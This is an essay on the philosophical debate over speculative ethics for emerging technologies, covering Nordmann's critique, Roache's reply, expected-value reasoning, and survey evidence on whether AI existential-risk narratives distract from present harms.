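# Philosophical defences of speculative ethics for emerging technologies

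## Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Speculative ethics is ethical reasoning about technologies or outcomes whose feasibility or likelihood nobody has established. One example is asking whether everyone would have a right to a drug that stops ageing, since nobody knows whether such a drug is possible. Philosophers disagree about whether speculative ethics is worth doing, and much of the disagreement goes back to *If and Then* (2007), a paper by the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann. He argued that a good deal of what ethicists were then writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement was credulous, wasteful and partly unintelligible.

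Such work usually concerns an emerging technology, meaning one that people are still researching or developing and whose final form and uses remain open. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, reviewed twelve earlier definitions and settled on five attributes. The technology is radically novel, grows relatively fast, keeps a certain coherence over time, and could considerably affect the economy and society, but that effect is still uncertain and ambiguous. This uncertainty makes ethicists' work difficult because the effects that most deserve their attention mostly lie in the future.

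AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, is probably the most contested scenario of this kind today. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses the term only for cases where AI systems themselves seize power, not for cases where a group of people uses AI to seize it. In a takeover, AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (which Bales calls domination), destroy people's capacity to build decent lives (incapacitation), or leave humans with no influence over where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement). Much of the writing on takeover is about disenfranchisement. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), leading experts regard the risk of takeover as substantial. Bales thinks the possibility is worth reflection but calls the case for its most radical forms speculative. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil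 (2026) have already used Nordmann's vocabulary to criticise the takeover scenario.

### The nanotechnology visions

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules. In the 1980s Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by placing atoms precisely. By the early 2000s enthusiasts imagined household factories the size of a microwave oven that would turn raw materials into laptops. Others expected nanotechnology to help repair ageing cells and extend life without limit, or to give people new senses and greater mental powers.

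The laboratories' work was more modest. In *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, Adam Keiper (2007) described most of it as materials science, with products such as cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial food containers. The US government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology but had put no research money into Drexler's machines.

Ethicists still had good reasons to get involved, some of them financial. In *Mind the gap*, Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer (2003) reviewed the literature and found very little serious research on the ethical, legal and social implications of nanotechnology. They warned that this lag could derail the field unless such research caught up with the science. The US Congress went further and required by law that part of the federal nanotechnology budget pay for the study of societal and ethical concerns. Keiper notes that the law mentioned the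 use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity.

### Three ways to respond

Nordmann begins by contrasting nanotechnology with the technologies ethicists were used to. Reproductive medicine had given them actual techniques to discuss, and they had discussed each new one soon after it appeared. Nanotechnology was a toolbox for later technologies, so there was not yet much to discuss. He saw three ways for an ethicist to respond.

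One response is to study only what is already present as the technology emerges. That includes whether scientists are honest about what they can do, who makes promises and who accepts them, how governments distribute research funds, and what visions the calls for funding promote. Another is to wait. Nordmann thought waiting had recently proved worthwhile, because the toxicity of nanoparticles had turned out to be a genuine problem and had started a new discussion about governing risk under uncertainty. The remaining response, the speculative ethics he attacks, is to treat issues that might emerge as if they had already arrived.

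Nordmann objects to only part of the ethics of enhancement. He agrees that producing effects people can already have, such as those of spectacles, cosmetic surgery and Viagra, calls for ethical and political attention. He objects to debates about indefinite life extension, mind-machine interfaces and expanded cognitive powers, all of which would need profound breakthroughs that seemed to him "theoretically possible at best".

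### Foreshortening the conditional

Nordmann identifies a habit in these debates that he calls "foreshortening the conditional". A speaker starts a sentence with a technology that might become possible, and by the end treats it as inevitable and its consequences as demanding attention now. Speakers claim, for example, that if people can connect brains directly to machines, machines will invade the privacy of thought; that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, societies must prepare their economies for global abundance; and that if machines acquire more agency, legislators must adjust the criminal code to hold them responsible.

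Conditionals are harmless in themselves, since someone who asserts one takes no position on whether its "if" clause will come true. Deriving a duty to act now therefore requires a further premise about how likely that is, or how soon, and foreshortening omits this premise.

Life extension is his clearest example. Nordmann accepts as legitimate the claim that if people could ever conquer ageing and become immortal, they would face the question whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version of this conditional, anyone who doubts that biomedical research can bring about immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. The wrong is now doubting research that may never produce a treatment, rather than withholding one that exists, and the accused is anyone sceptical today, rather than some future person who has a cure. It would follow that everyone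 has an obligation to support the research, however remote its chance of success.

Nordmann's evidence only partly supports this example. He cites a remark by the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, from an interview by Miller and Wilsdon, in *The man who wants to live forever*. De Grey said that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, but he did not mention murder, and he told his interviewers, "We're not talking about immortality here." He also predicted radical increases in life expectancy within 20 to 30 years, thought that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60, and called the elimination of ageing humanity's primary duty. De Grey therefore did attach an urgent obligation to an uncertain forecast, but Nordmann extended his remarks into a charge of complicity in murder.

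Nordmann describes several ways in which writers drop the "if". Sometimes they rely on other people's predictions. In 2006 a Guardian journalist described brain implants and a life expectancy of 110 within 30 years, and called this the most conservative of the scenarios under debate, without having consulted cognitive scientists or medical researchers about it. Sometimes writers extrapolate from an exponential curve, as in a forecast that brain-computer interfaces might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The model for such curves is Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power. The computer industry used Moore's Law as a roadmap, so it was partly self-fulfilling, and its success there is poor evidence that every other technology will follow the same path.

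He also acknowledges that some authors commit the fault much less than others. The philosophers James Moor and John Weckert heavily qualified their discussion of the possibility of tapping a person's brain, and thought it might be hard to read anyone's thoughts this way. Participants at a 2006 German conference of legal and data-protection experts discussed the same technology with fewer qualifications. When they considered the privacy of brain images, they supposed that the most extravagant claims of neuroscience were true.

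The physicist Richard Jones heard Nordmann present the argument at a meeting outside Edinburgh and drew a political consequence from it in *Against nanoethics*. If people come to believe that a technology is inevitable, they stop asking whether they could steer it or choose another path, so preparing for a future can weaken the sense that anyone has a choice about it.

### Conflation and the burden of proof

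Other writers present radical enhancement, without using curves, as more of what people have always done. Nordmann quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who described agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport as attempts to transcend human nature. If that is right, anyone who objects to redesigning humans seems to deny the obvious fact that humans have always changed along with their tools.

Nordmann calls this conflation, and he thinks Caplan is wrong about the tools. Agriculture and plumbing made the world more manageable for beings with limited bodies and minds, without removing those limits. Such technologies did change human values and identities, but they also brought new dependencies, new kinds of ignorance and new problems of survival, so they hardly amounted to transcendence. They also belonged to a tradition of education, ingenuity and public works, whereas enhancement is envisioned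 as freeing individuals from having to use their ingenuity at all.

Nordmann's reply draws on a distinction between engineering *for* the body and engineering *of* the body. A lever is engineering for the body, because it lets a weak person move a heavy stone without making the person stronger. Nordmann holds that all known technology is of this kind, though he admits in a footnote that readers will produce counter-examples, and limits his claim to the technology he knows and understands. He also says that the distinction concerns attitudes to technology, not the size of a change, which makes it hard to apply. He classes vaccines with spectacles, even though a vaccine alters the body, often for years, so it isn't obvious what a device would have to do to count as engineering of the body. However, he can answer Caplan with the much weaker claim that the fact that people have always used tools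 is no evidence that any particular tool is coming.

Nordmann also objects that speculative ethics reverses the burden of proof. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that much opposition to human enhancement may come from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for how things already are. Under their test, someone who objects to both lowering and raising human intelligence seems to think its current level is the best possible. If they can give no reason for thinking so, bias is a likely explanation. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people who believe human societies are threatened have to produce evidence before anyone will act. With cognitive enhancement, he complains, those who decline to prepare for an unknowable future must justify themselves. He likens this to the creationist demand that biologists offer absolute proof of evolution or else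 accept creationism as one more unproven theory. His complaint applies equally to opponents of enhancement who accept the burden and write lengthy arguments against technologies that nobody has.

This conflates two burdens. As Nordmann describes it, the test concerns whether greater intelligence would be good, which people can consider without predicting anything. He concedes that his criticism does not straightforwardly apply to a further test in the same paper. His criticism is stronger where likelihood is the issue, as when he accuses Bostrom of inferring from uncertainty about human-level AI that it is important to consider its arrival within 50 years.

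### Credulity

From this survey Nordmann draws three charges, which need separate answers because they rest on different premises.

Nordmann's charge of credulity assumes that a forecast should guide ethical work only if it rests on evidence about what people will be able to build. He argues that the forecasts behind the enhancement debate rest on visionary claims, extrapolated trends and the lack of proof that the technologies are impossible, so they should not guide ethical work, however tough-minded they sound. He also argues that when ethicists debate whether a technology would be good, they make it easier to believe that the technology is on its way. People who reject the imagined future with moral outrage contribute to this as much as its promoters do, since both proceed as if it were coming.

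Nordmann's argument relies on the difference between physical and technical possibility. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature do not forbid it, and technically possible if people can build it. Nordmann thinks that promoters of nanotechnology constantly infer technical possibility from physical possibility, and that nothing supports the inference. He borrows a parallel from Alasdair Urquhart, who pointed out that a Turing machine able to pass for human in conversation exists in the purely mathematical sense, which does not mean that anyone can construct one. Engineers have since built chatbots that can pass for human in conversation, so the boundary between what the laws of nature allow and what people can build moves over time. The distinction is still sound, but the example undermines confidence in anyone's judgement, including that of sceptics, about where the boundary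 will be in twenty years.

Nordmann proposed that technical assessment come before ethics. The recommendations Jones reproduces in *Against nanoethics* include a committee of historians and statisticians to examine Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential technological growth, and a report from a scientific academy on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. Nordmann also wanted scientists and engineers with the courage to say in public which physically possible things are also technically feasible. He wrote that, as a citizen, he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for humans to engineer everything that a few laws of nature do not rule out.

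Two years later he returned to the subject with Arie Rip, who works on science and technology policy. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical consideration of its predicted applications, because ethicists' attention made the predictions look respectable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* reports that critics now make the same complaint about ethicists who write about future AI systems, saying that they lend credence to marketing.

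### Waste

The charge that speculative ethics wastes ethical concern would hold even if some of the forecasts were respectable. Ethical concern is scarce, and whatever people give to incredible futures is unavailable for developments already under way, some of which need a great deal of it.

Nordmann's main example is deep-brain stimulation. While ethicists discussed machines that would read thoughts out of the brain, doctors were already using implanted devices to act on it. Switching on a device could give patients with tremors or debilitating depression a nearly normal life, and it could also influence mood. This real and disturbing power over a person's mind attracted less interest than the imaginary machines. His other examples are "smart" environments built from networks of radio-frequency tags, and the new materials that nanotechnology was actually producing. He observes that hardly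 any technical development of the twentieth century had greater consequences than the introduction of materials like plastics.

In a 2007 collection on nanoethics, the editors had already argued that scenarios of advanced nanotechnology were disruptive enough to merit consideration even if the technology was only a remote possibility. They thought it better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this leaves out the opportunity cost, which is what else the same people could have done with their time.

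That reply is correct, but its strength depends on facts that neither paper supplies. By 2009 Nordmann and Rip had counted a dedicated journal, at least ten monographs and collections, and more than 100 papers and reports. They judged that most nanoethics was too futuristic, but didn't say how many of these publications were speculative. Nor did they show that an ethicist who stopped writing about thought-reading would take up deep-brain stimulation. The ethicist might have turned to another far-off subject, or the visions might have brought people into the field who later worked on nearer problems. The argument from scarcity gives a reason to compare the uses of ethical attention, and the comparison could in principle favour a speculative topic.

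### Unintelligibility

The last charge is the most ambitious. It concerns only questions about transformed human beings, and it says that some of these have no clear meaning. In outline, Nordmann's reasoning is this:

1. To judge that a change would improve human beings as whole persons, someone needs a standpoint from which to compare them before and after.
2. People judge from the wants and values that their present lives have given them, and they cannot, strictly speaking, imagine themselves as something other than they are.
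3. So nobody occupies the standpoint that the comparison requires.
4. Participants in the debate get round this by treating a human being as a technical system with separate functions, and by asking whether each function could perform better.
5. A better function is not the same thing as a better human being, so they have changed the question.

Nordmann asks, for instance, whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He argues that we have no vantage point from which to tell, and that for all anyone knows, a crowd of Gandhis and Kings would start fighting one another. He then considers other standpoints for judging the future and finds problems with each. An eternally fixed human nature is historically implausible. The status quo is an arbitrary standard, and the question already assumes that it will be gone. Deciding on behalf of future people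 is paternalistic, but leaving everything to their choices means giving up ethical judgement. He thinks the remaining option is to ask why people should accept a particular technological promise now, which they can do from their present standpoint.

Nordmann says that he cannot fully develop this argument and refers readers to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. It is the weakest of the three. He grants that a person can easily wish to compose like Beethoven or play the piano like Glenn Gould, because education and practice are familiar routes to such improvements. But then people can compare themselves with a better version of themselves, at least one ability at a time, and it is unclear why the comparison should lose its meaning when the route is an implant instead of practice. His argument is stronger when it concerns a wholly new kind of being, whose wants and satisfactions nobody can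 now describe. Scenarios in which human beings stay as they are, such as AI takeover, do not raise this difficulty, because people who had lost control of their future would need no new standpoint to understand the loss.

### Why climate change is a legitimate conditional

Warnings about climate change also have an if-and-then form, but Nordmann does not object to them. His example is the warning that, if present warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. He says people used this conditional as background when asking whether there was reason to believe that the warming would continue and whether anyone could prevent it. These questions concern the present and the past, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

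Forecasts of warming also rest on different evidence. They assume no entirely new capability and no dramatic breakthrough in basic science. The public and politicians took care to convince themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before they looked for ways to slow it. In a physical model, the outcome follows from initial conditions that humans have created. For Nordmann, foreshortening consists partly in failing to inspect present conditions, which alone determine whether the "if" can come true. He even says that one can recognise reasonable extrapolations without looking at the extrapolated scenario, for example by checking whether it underwrites research that somebody is funding.

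For Nordmann, then, a harm in the distant future can still be a legitimate concern if an identifiable process leads to it from the present. Climate change is a convenient example for him, though, because the process was already under way and scientists could measure it. A new technology nearly always needs some breakthrough that has not happened yet, and if every such breakthrough made a scenario illegitimate, ethicists could say very little about any technology before it worked.

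### What Nordmann allows

Nordmann still accepts that philosophers can use improbable scenarios to press an issue, as they have always done. Descartes imagined an evil demon who deceives us about all we perceive, and later philosophers imagined a brain kept alive in a vat. Philosophers take such stories seriously enough to learn from them, including about values that might guide decisions about the future, but "not seriously enough to believe them". Enhancement can serve the same purpose by letting people ask whether, given a free choice of body and mind, they would pick roughly the ones they already have. He thinks hardly any question is more telling for people who want to understand themselves, and it requires no belief about what surgeons or engineers will be able to do. Science fiction works because its readers suspend disbelief and can stop worrying about what is likely.

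Nordmann therefore objects to one way of using scenarios. He has no complaint about imagining a machine that reads thoughts in order to ask what people value in the privacy of their minds. But when someone presents the machine as foresight and demands laws against it, he asks for evidence that anyone can build it. He also recommends using scenarios for what he calls vision assessment, which means examining the credibility, assumptions and effects of present promises and fears about a technology. Even when the technology does not exist, these visions attract money and attention now, and they imply criticisms of the present, such as the idea that an ordinary human body is defective.

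This position's stability depends on whether people can keep the uses of speculation apart, and Nordmann and Rip doubted that they reliably do. They accepted that speculation "is part of how ethics works and has to work", but pointed out that discussing hypothetical cases easily makes them seem like actual developments. Social scientists add to the confusion when they show the public dramatic visions to get interesting responses. But even on Nordmann's account, a thought experiment that reveals values which might guide decisions has some bearing on policy, and he does not say how much.

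In their 2009 commentary, Nordmann and Rip ask for "less speculation", a more modest demand than the 2007 paper suggests. The commentary drops the claim that questions about transformed humans are unintelligible and argues instead from opportunity costs and from promises that nobody has checked. Nordmann and Rip recommend that ethicists help to test the quality of such promises, because few institutions hold anyone to account for the claims they make for nanotechnology. One example is the promise of better diagnosis. More data improve diagnosis only if someone can link them causally to a disease, yet ethicists had worried about a future in which doctors could detect many diseases that they could not treat.

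They also want ethicists to stop treating nanotechnology as one thing. Antibacterial surfaces, smaller semiconductors and regenerative medicine raise different questions, and scientists find it easier to discuss those than a coming industrial revolution. Rotolo and colleagues later made the similar point that emerging technologies often go under a single label when analysts might do better to treat them separately.

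Keiper had meanwhile attacked nanoethics on different grounds in the spring 2007 issue of *The New Atlantis*. He thought the discipline premature. When bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, bioethicists already had medicine and decades of biotechnology to study, whereas he saw nanoethicists trying to regulate the hypothetical effects of machines that might prove impossible. He argued that they had no agreed facts, and that their proposals, such as arms control for weapons that did not exist, had no connection with practical politics. He also criticised them for taking their values as given instead of asking which human goods were worth defending. On this last point he wanted ethicists to be more philosophically ambitious, while Nordmann mostly wanted them to attend to nearer problems. Keiper still thought forecasts were unavoidable, because people have to make predictions about the future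 in order to decide what to do now.

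## Roache's reply that value matters more than likelihood

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in the journal *NanoEthics* in 2008, concentrating on his charge that speculative ethics wastes scarce ethical concern. Her reply does not depend on the enhancement technologies being likely. She called the issue of speculation "a red herring" and argued that ethicists, scientists and others should focus on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not that means working on something speculative.

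Roache used "ethicists" broadly, to mean anyone whose job is to decide how best to prepare for future scientific developments. Her advice therefore applies to officials who choose research programmes as well as philosophers who choose what to write about next, and the officials can shift far more attention from one subject to another.

### The argument step by step

Roache's reasoning runs roughly as follows, with step 4 added to make the link between the others explicit:

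1. Ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable.
2. If ethicists avoided every unacceptably speculative scenario, science would progress without ethical guidance.
3. Ethicists would also have to give up some of their most important projects.
4. So a policy of avoiding speculation would sometimes make them pass over what is most valuable.
5. They should therefore choose subjects by the value at stake, and should not reject one merely because it is speculative.

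Likelihood still counts on Roache's view. She points out that cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be harmful enough, and she makes the same objection to Weckert and Moor, who wanted precaution to cover only credible threats. Cost-benefit analysis compares options by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A low probability reduces the total, but a large enough value can make up for it. Nordmann treats likelihood more like a threshold that a forecast must meet before ethicists spend time on its implications.

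Step 2 is plausible as a claim about a complete ban. In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) points out that people expect an emerging technology's future effects to outweigh its present ones, so an ethicist who studied only the present effects would usually miss the more important part. Rueda adds that familiar problems may change with the technology. Someone concerned about war or inequality today therefore has a reason to ask how enhanced soldiers, or enhancements that only the rich can afford, would affect those problems.

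But Nordmann did not propose a complete ban. Under his rules, scientists would still get advice about toxic nanoparticles and deep-brain stimulation, but none about consequences that depend on a breakthrough nobody has made. As an objection to him, step 2 therefore shows only that scientists would get less ethical guidance. Roache reads him generously when he asks whose job it is to remind scientists of the difference between a therapeutic brain implant and a machine controlled by thought. She takes him to want scientists to be clear about what achieving their visions would involve, not to stop imagining what might be possible.

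Step 3 is harder for Nordmann to answer, because his own remedy, technical assessment before ethics, depends on something like it. Such assessments take money and experts' time, and nobody would commission one for a vision that would hardly matter if it came true. Whoever decides which visions to assess has to judge the stakes, at least roughly, before knowing the likelihood. Similarly, whether much longer lives would be good is part of the case for or against funding research on slowing ageing, and a government has to consider it before anyone knows whether the research will succeed.

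### How much of Nordmann's case survives

Roache sets aside Nordmann's complaints that speculative ethicists make remote scenarios look too probable and that some of their questions are unintelligible. She holds that these concerns do not by themselves make a compelling case against speculation, and that the unintelligibility problem arguably does not exist.

Roache can probably ignore unintelligibility in most cases, since Nordmann's argument for it was weak. But her conclusion depends on his being wrong about it. If nobody could meaningfully say whether a radically altered being would be better off than a present human, ethicists would have no value to maximise in that scenario, and the advice to pursue whatever is most valuable would be empty.

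Inflated probability is more serious, because an expected-value calculation multiplies everything else by the probability. An ethicist who believes a forecast that puts the probability ten times too high will overrate the subject's importance by a factor of ten. Roache gives a reason to expect such errors when she notes that people judge a scenario's likelihood partly by how desirable they find it and by whether the activity leading to it is voluntary, controllable and familiar. Someone who has spent years thinking about a wonderful or terrible future may therefore misjudge its probability. If Nordmann is right that the debate itself makes a technology seem closer, a value-maximiser ought to count that effect against the debate too.

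So anyone who follows Roache's advice still needs the technical scrutiny that Nordmann asked for. Nordmann and Rip, who list her paper among those promoting speculative ethics, apply such scrutiny to implants that read thoughts. The brain is plastic, so many of its functions have no simple location, and other regions may take over functions from the part with the implant. Visions of such implants also assume that linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology will advance as quickly as sensors and imaging, although those fields tend to progress much more slowly. Both points are reasons to think the implants less likely or further off, though not impossible. Grunwald, who places Roache's paper in the more nuanced discussion that followed Nordmann's attack, likewise holds that ethics depends on assumptions about the future and has to examine what anyone can know about them.

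Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening the conditional also holds, but it does not apply to an explicit expected-value argument, which supplies the missing premise about likelihood. Roache observes that Nordmann does not attribute the accusation in his example about immortality and murder to anyone, including de Grey, and she reads the example as an illustration of how ethical deliberation can escalate into a demand for action. On that reading, it matters little that de Grey never made the accusation.

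### Is ethical concern scarce?

King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), give two cases where one subject may have taken attention from others. One comes from the early years of nanotechnology, when people worried that self-replicating machines might turn the world into "grey goo". King and colleagues think this scenario probably took attention that ethicists could have given to the toxicity of nanomaterials and their effects on living systems. That is a reasonable guess, but they do not say how much work on toxicity the scare delayed.

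Their other case concerns stem cell research, where ethicists were so preoccupied with the moral status of embryos that they neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women, the commodification of human tissue and the ownership of immortal cell lines. King and colleagues infer that moral consideration is scarce, and warn that scenarios about remaking human nature could divert still more of it. The inference seems fair, but deriving embryonic stem cells destroys embryos, so the issue that crowded out the others was already a present one. The case fits a point that Rueda credits to Roache, that pressing current issues may distract people from more important future ones.

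In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that speculative scenarios in neuroethics have taken up attention that the treatment and care of patients needed. But he also mentions areas that still have no developed ethical discourse, including traffic safety, insurance, building and foreign aid. He says that most applied ethics grew out of the ethics of a few professions. If so, much of the neglect is older than speculative ethics.

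The total supply of ethical attention is not fixed either, since funders can enlarge it. The Human Genome Project set aside five per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, which according to Hansson created considerable resources for applied ethics in the early 1990s. Many philosophers apparently took this as an opportunity to discuss futuristic scenarios, and later funding for nanotechnology gave them more opportunities. Rueda adds that the number of bioethicists is growing, that their careers are long, and that many who wrote about enhancement have also worked on vaccine distribution or preventing infectious diseases.

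Scarcity still matters in a weaker form, because nobody can spend the same hour or the same grant twice. Even when the money is new, the funder could have used it for something else. Rueda mentions the estimate that only 10% of global health research funding goes to conditions that cause 90% of the world's disease burden. He accepts that some problems are probably more important than future enhancement, and concludes that enhancement should get less academic attention, though still some.

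It is also unclear who could carry out the reallocation, since no one controls how the world's ethical concern is distributed. Individual ethicists choose subjects that interest them and that they know about, and Rueda defends their freedom to do so even when the work has no obvious use. Funding bodies have more influence, but it is mostly limited to their own calls for proposals. Nordmann's word "squander" fits a funder or a research council better than it fits a philosopher who has written a paper on immortality.

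Even for a funder, step 1 of Roache's argument is open to dispute. Rueda treats the allocation of ethicists' work as a question of distributive justice, and people who suffer from famine or chronic illness may have a claim to help even when work elsewhere has a larger expected benefit. That claim would have to rest on how badly off they are, or on how little anyone has done for them. It can't rest on their problems being present ones because, as Rueda says, a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. Someone who accepts such claims can agree with Roache that speculation is a side issue and still reject maximisation.

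### What an hour of work achieves

Suppose someone does want to maximise value, and has an hour to spend on one of two harms. A present harm is certain to occur and will destroy 1,000 units of value. A remote harm has a 1% chance of occurring and would destroy 1,000,000 units. The numbers are invented, and the last column is the product of the others.

| Harm | Probability | Size if it occurs | Share of the harm that an hour's work removes | Expected benefit of the hour |
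| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 unit |
| Remote, easier to influence | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 units |
| Remote, harder to influence | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 units |

The expected size of the remote harm is 10,000 units, ten times that of the present one, which supports Roache. But the ethicist is choosing where to work, and so needs to compare how much of each harm the work would remove. If an hour's work removes the same share of either harm, it does more good when directed at the remote one. If the share it removes of the remote harm is a hundred times smaller, it does ten times as much good when directed at the present one. The two are equal when an hour removes 0.01% of the remote harm. The ranking therefore depends on tractability as well as on stakes and likelihood, and "focus on what is most valuable" is good advice only if it takes all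 three into account.

The example also shows how much a credulous forecast can distort the comparison. If the true probability of the remote harm is 0.1% instead of 1%, the 10 units in the middle row become 1 and the advantage disappears. The harder version in the last row would need a probability of 10% to match the present harm.

Present harms are often more tractable than speculative ones. An ethicist who studies deep-brain stimulation can talk to patients whose moods have changed and propose a better consent procedure, while one who studies thought-reading machines has no users to ask and no design to improve. But some present harms continue for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of ethical analysis. Another paper on why famine is wrong, for example, would probably do very little to prevent it. The hundredth paper on a subject also usually adds less than the first, whether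 the subject is grey goo or the moral status of embryos.

To include displacement in the calculation, suppose that each hour of work on the remote harm takes *d* hours away from work on the present one. The net benefit of that hour is then the figure in the last column minus *d* units. For the easier remote harm, the net benefit is positive even if *d* is 1, when every speculative hour replaces an hour of present-day work. For the harder one, it is positive only if *d* is below 0.1. Nordmann and Rip's appeal to opportunity costs is strongest if *d* is close to 1. But *d* could be close to 0 if speculative subjects bring new people or money into ethics, and it would be negative if worry about remote harms made people more attentive to present ones. The value of *d* is an empirical question, and the closest thing to a measurement comes from the debate about AI.

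### Whether talk of remote risks displaces present ones

Critics of concern about existential risk from AI, which here mostly means human extinction, make the same complaint that Nordmann made about enhancement. A 2023 *Nature* editorial called for people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and a *Washington Post* article on how Stanford and other elite universities had become fixated on the subject.

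In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and allowed each person to take part only once.

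Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into groups. One read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis were true, people who had read about existential threats should have given lower ratings to immediate harms.

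The table gives the effects of the existential headlines in scale points. An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | not reported | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
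| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5) | not reported | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | not reported | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | not reported | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and most of the estimated effects on concern about immediate harm were also positive. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which just missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger third study, where the coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop that large looks unlikely. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines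 they had read.

This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the kind of distraction that worried Nordmann. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight afterwards, whereas the complaint is about years of coverage. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas scarcity matters only when people have to choose. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

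Surveys of the public also leave out the people who allocate resources. A foundation may move its grants, a doctoral student may choose to study AI takeover instead of algorithmic bias, and a parliamentary committee may devote its hearings to extinction, all without any change in what newspaper readers think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

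Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, address the institutional version. They reconstruct the distraction argument from the popular press as having two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI systems that do not yet exist. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

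Swoboda and colleagues think the distraction argument fails mostly on causation. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, and may also explain the growing fear. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They also cite steady or rising search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported.

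One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023 and so has a position in this dispute. The objections to the causal claims are still good. The positive evidence is weaker because it consists of selected examples and trends without a comparison. Funding for AI ethics could have grown, but by less than it otherwise would have. California's legislators spent time drafting, debating and passing the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom vetoed it, and the veto does not show what else they would have done with that time. A better test would track grants, research posts or committee hours across institutions that took up existential risk at different times.

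Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Their example is data governance. Someone concerned with current harms might prioritise cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, but on some models of existential risk this would do nothing to reduce that risk. A regulator that could adopt only one kind of safety measure would have to choose between addressing current harms and addressing existential risk.

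## Imagined technologies as a way to clarify values

Roache also made an argument that doesn't depend on how likely an imagined technology is. She wrote that philosophers have long known that speculating about incredible scenarios is one of the most effective ways to discover deeply held values. Value clarification means using an imagined case in this way to find out what we value and why. If a story about a mind-reading machine teaches someone why privacy matters to them, the lesson holds even if nobody can build the machine. Nordmann accepted thought experiments of this kind, so the disagreement is mostly about how much they can establish and how strange a case can become before people's reactions to it stop being informative.

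### Isolating a value

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. He asked whether anyone should plug in for life. Good experiences and real achievements usually come together, so it is hard to tell which of them people care about. The machine supplies the experiences without the achievements, so anyone who declines to plug in seems to value something besides how their life feels.

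That inference can go wrong, as an experiment can, if more than one thing has changed. People may decline to enter the machine because they distrust the operators or are attached to the life they have. One check is to reverse the case and suppose you have been in the machine all along and may now leave. If you would rather stay, your earlier refusal may have come more from attachment to the familiar than from a preference for reality.

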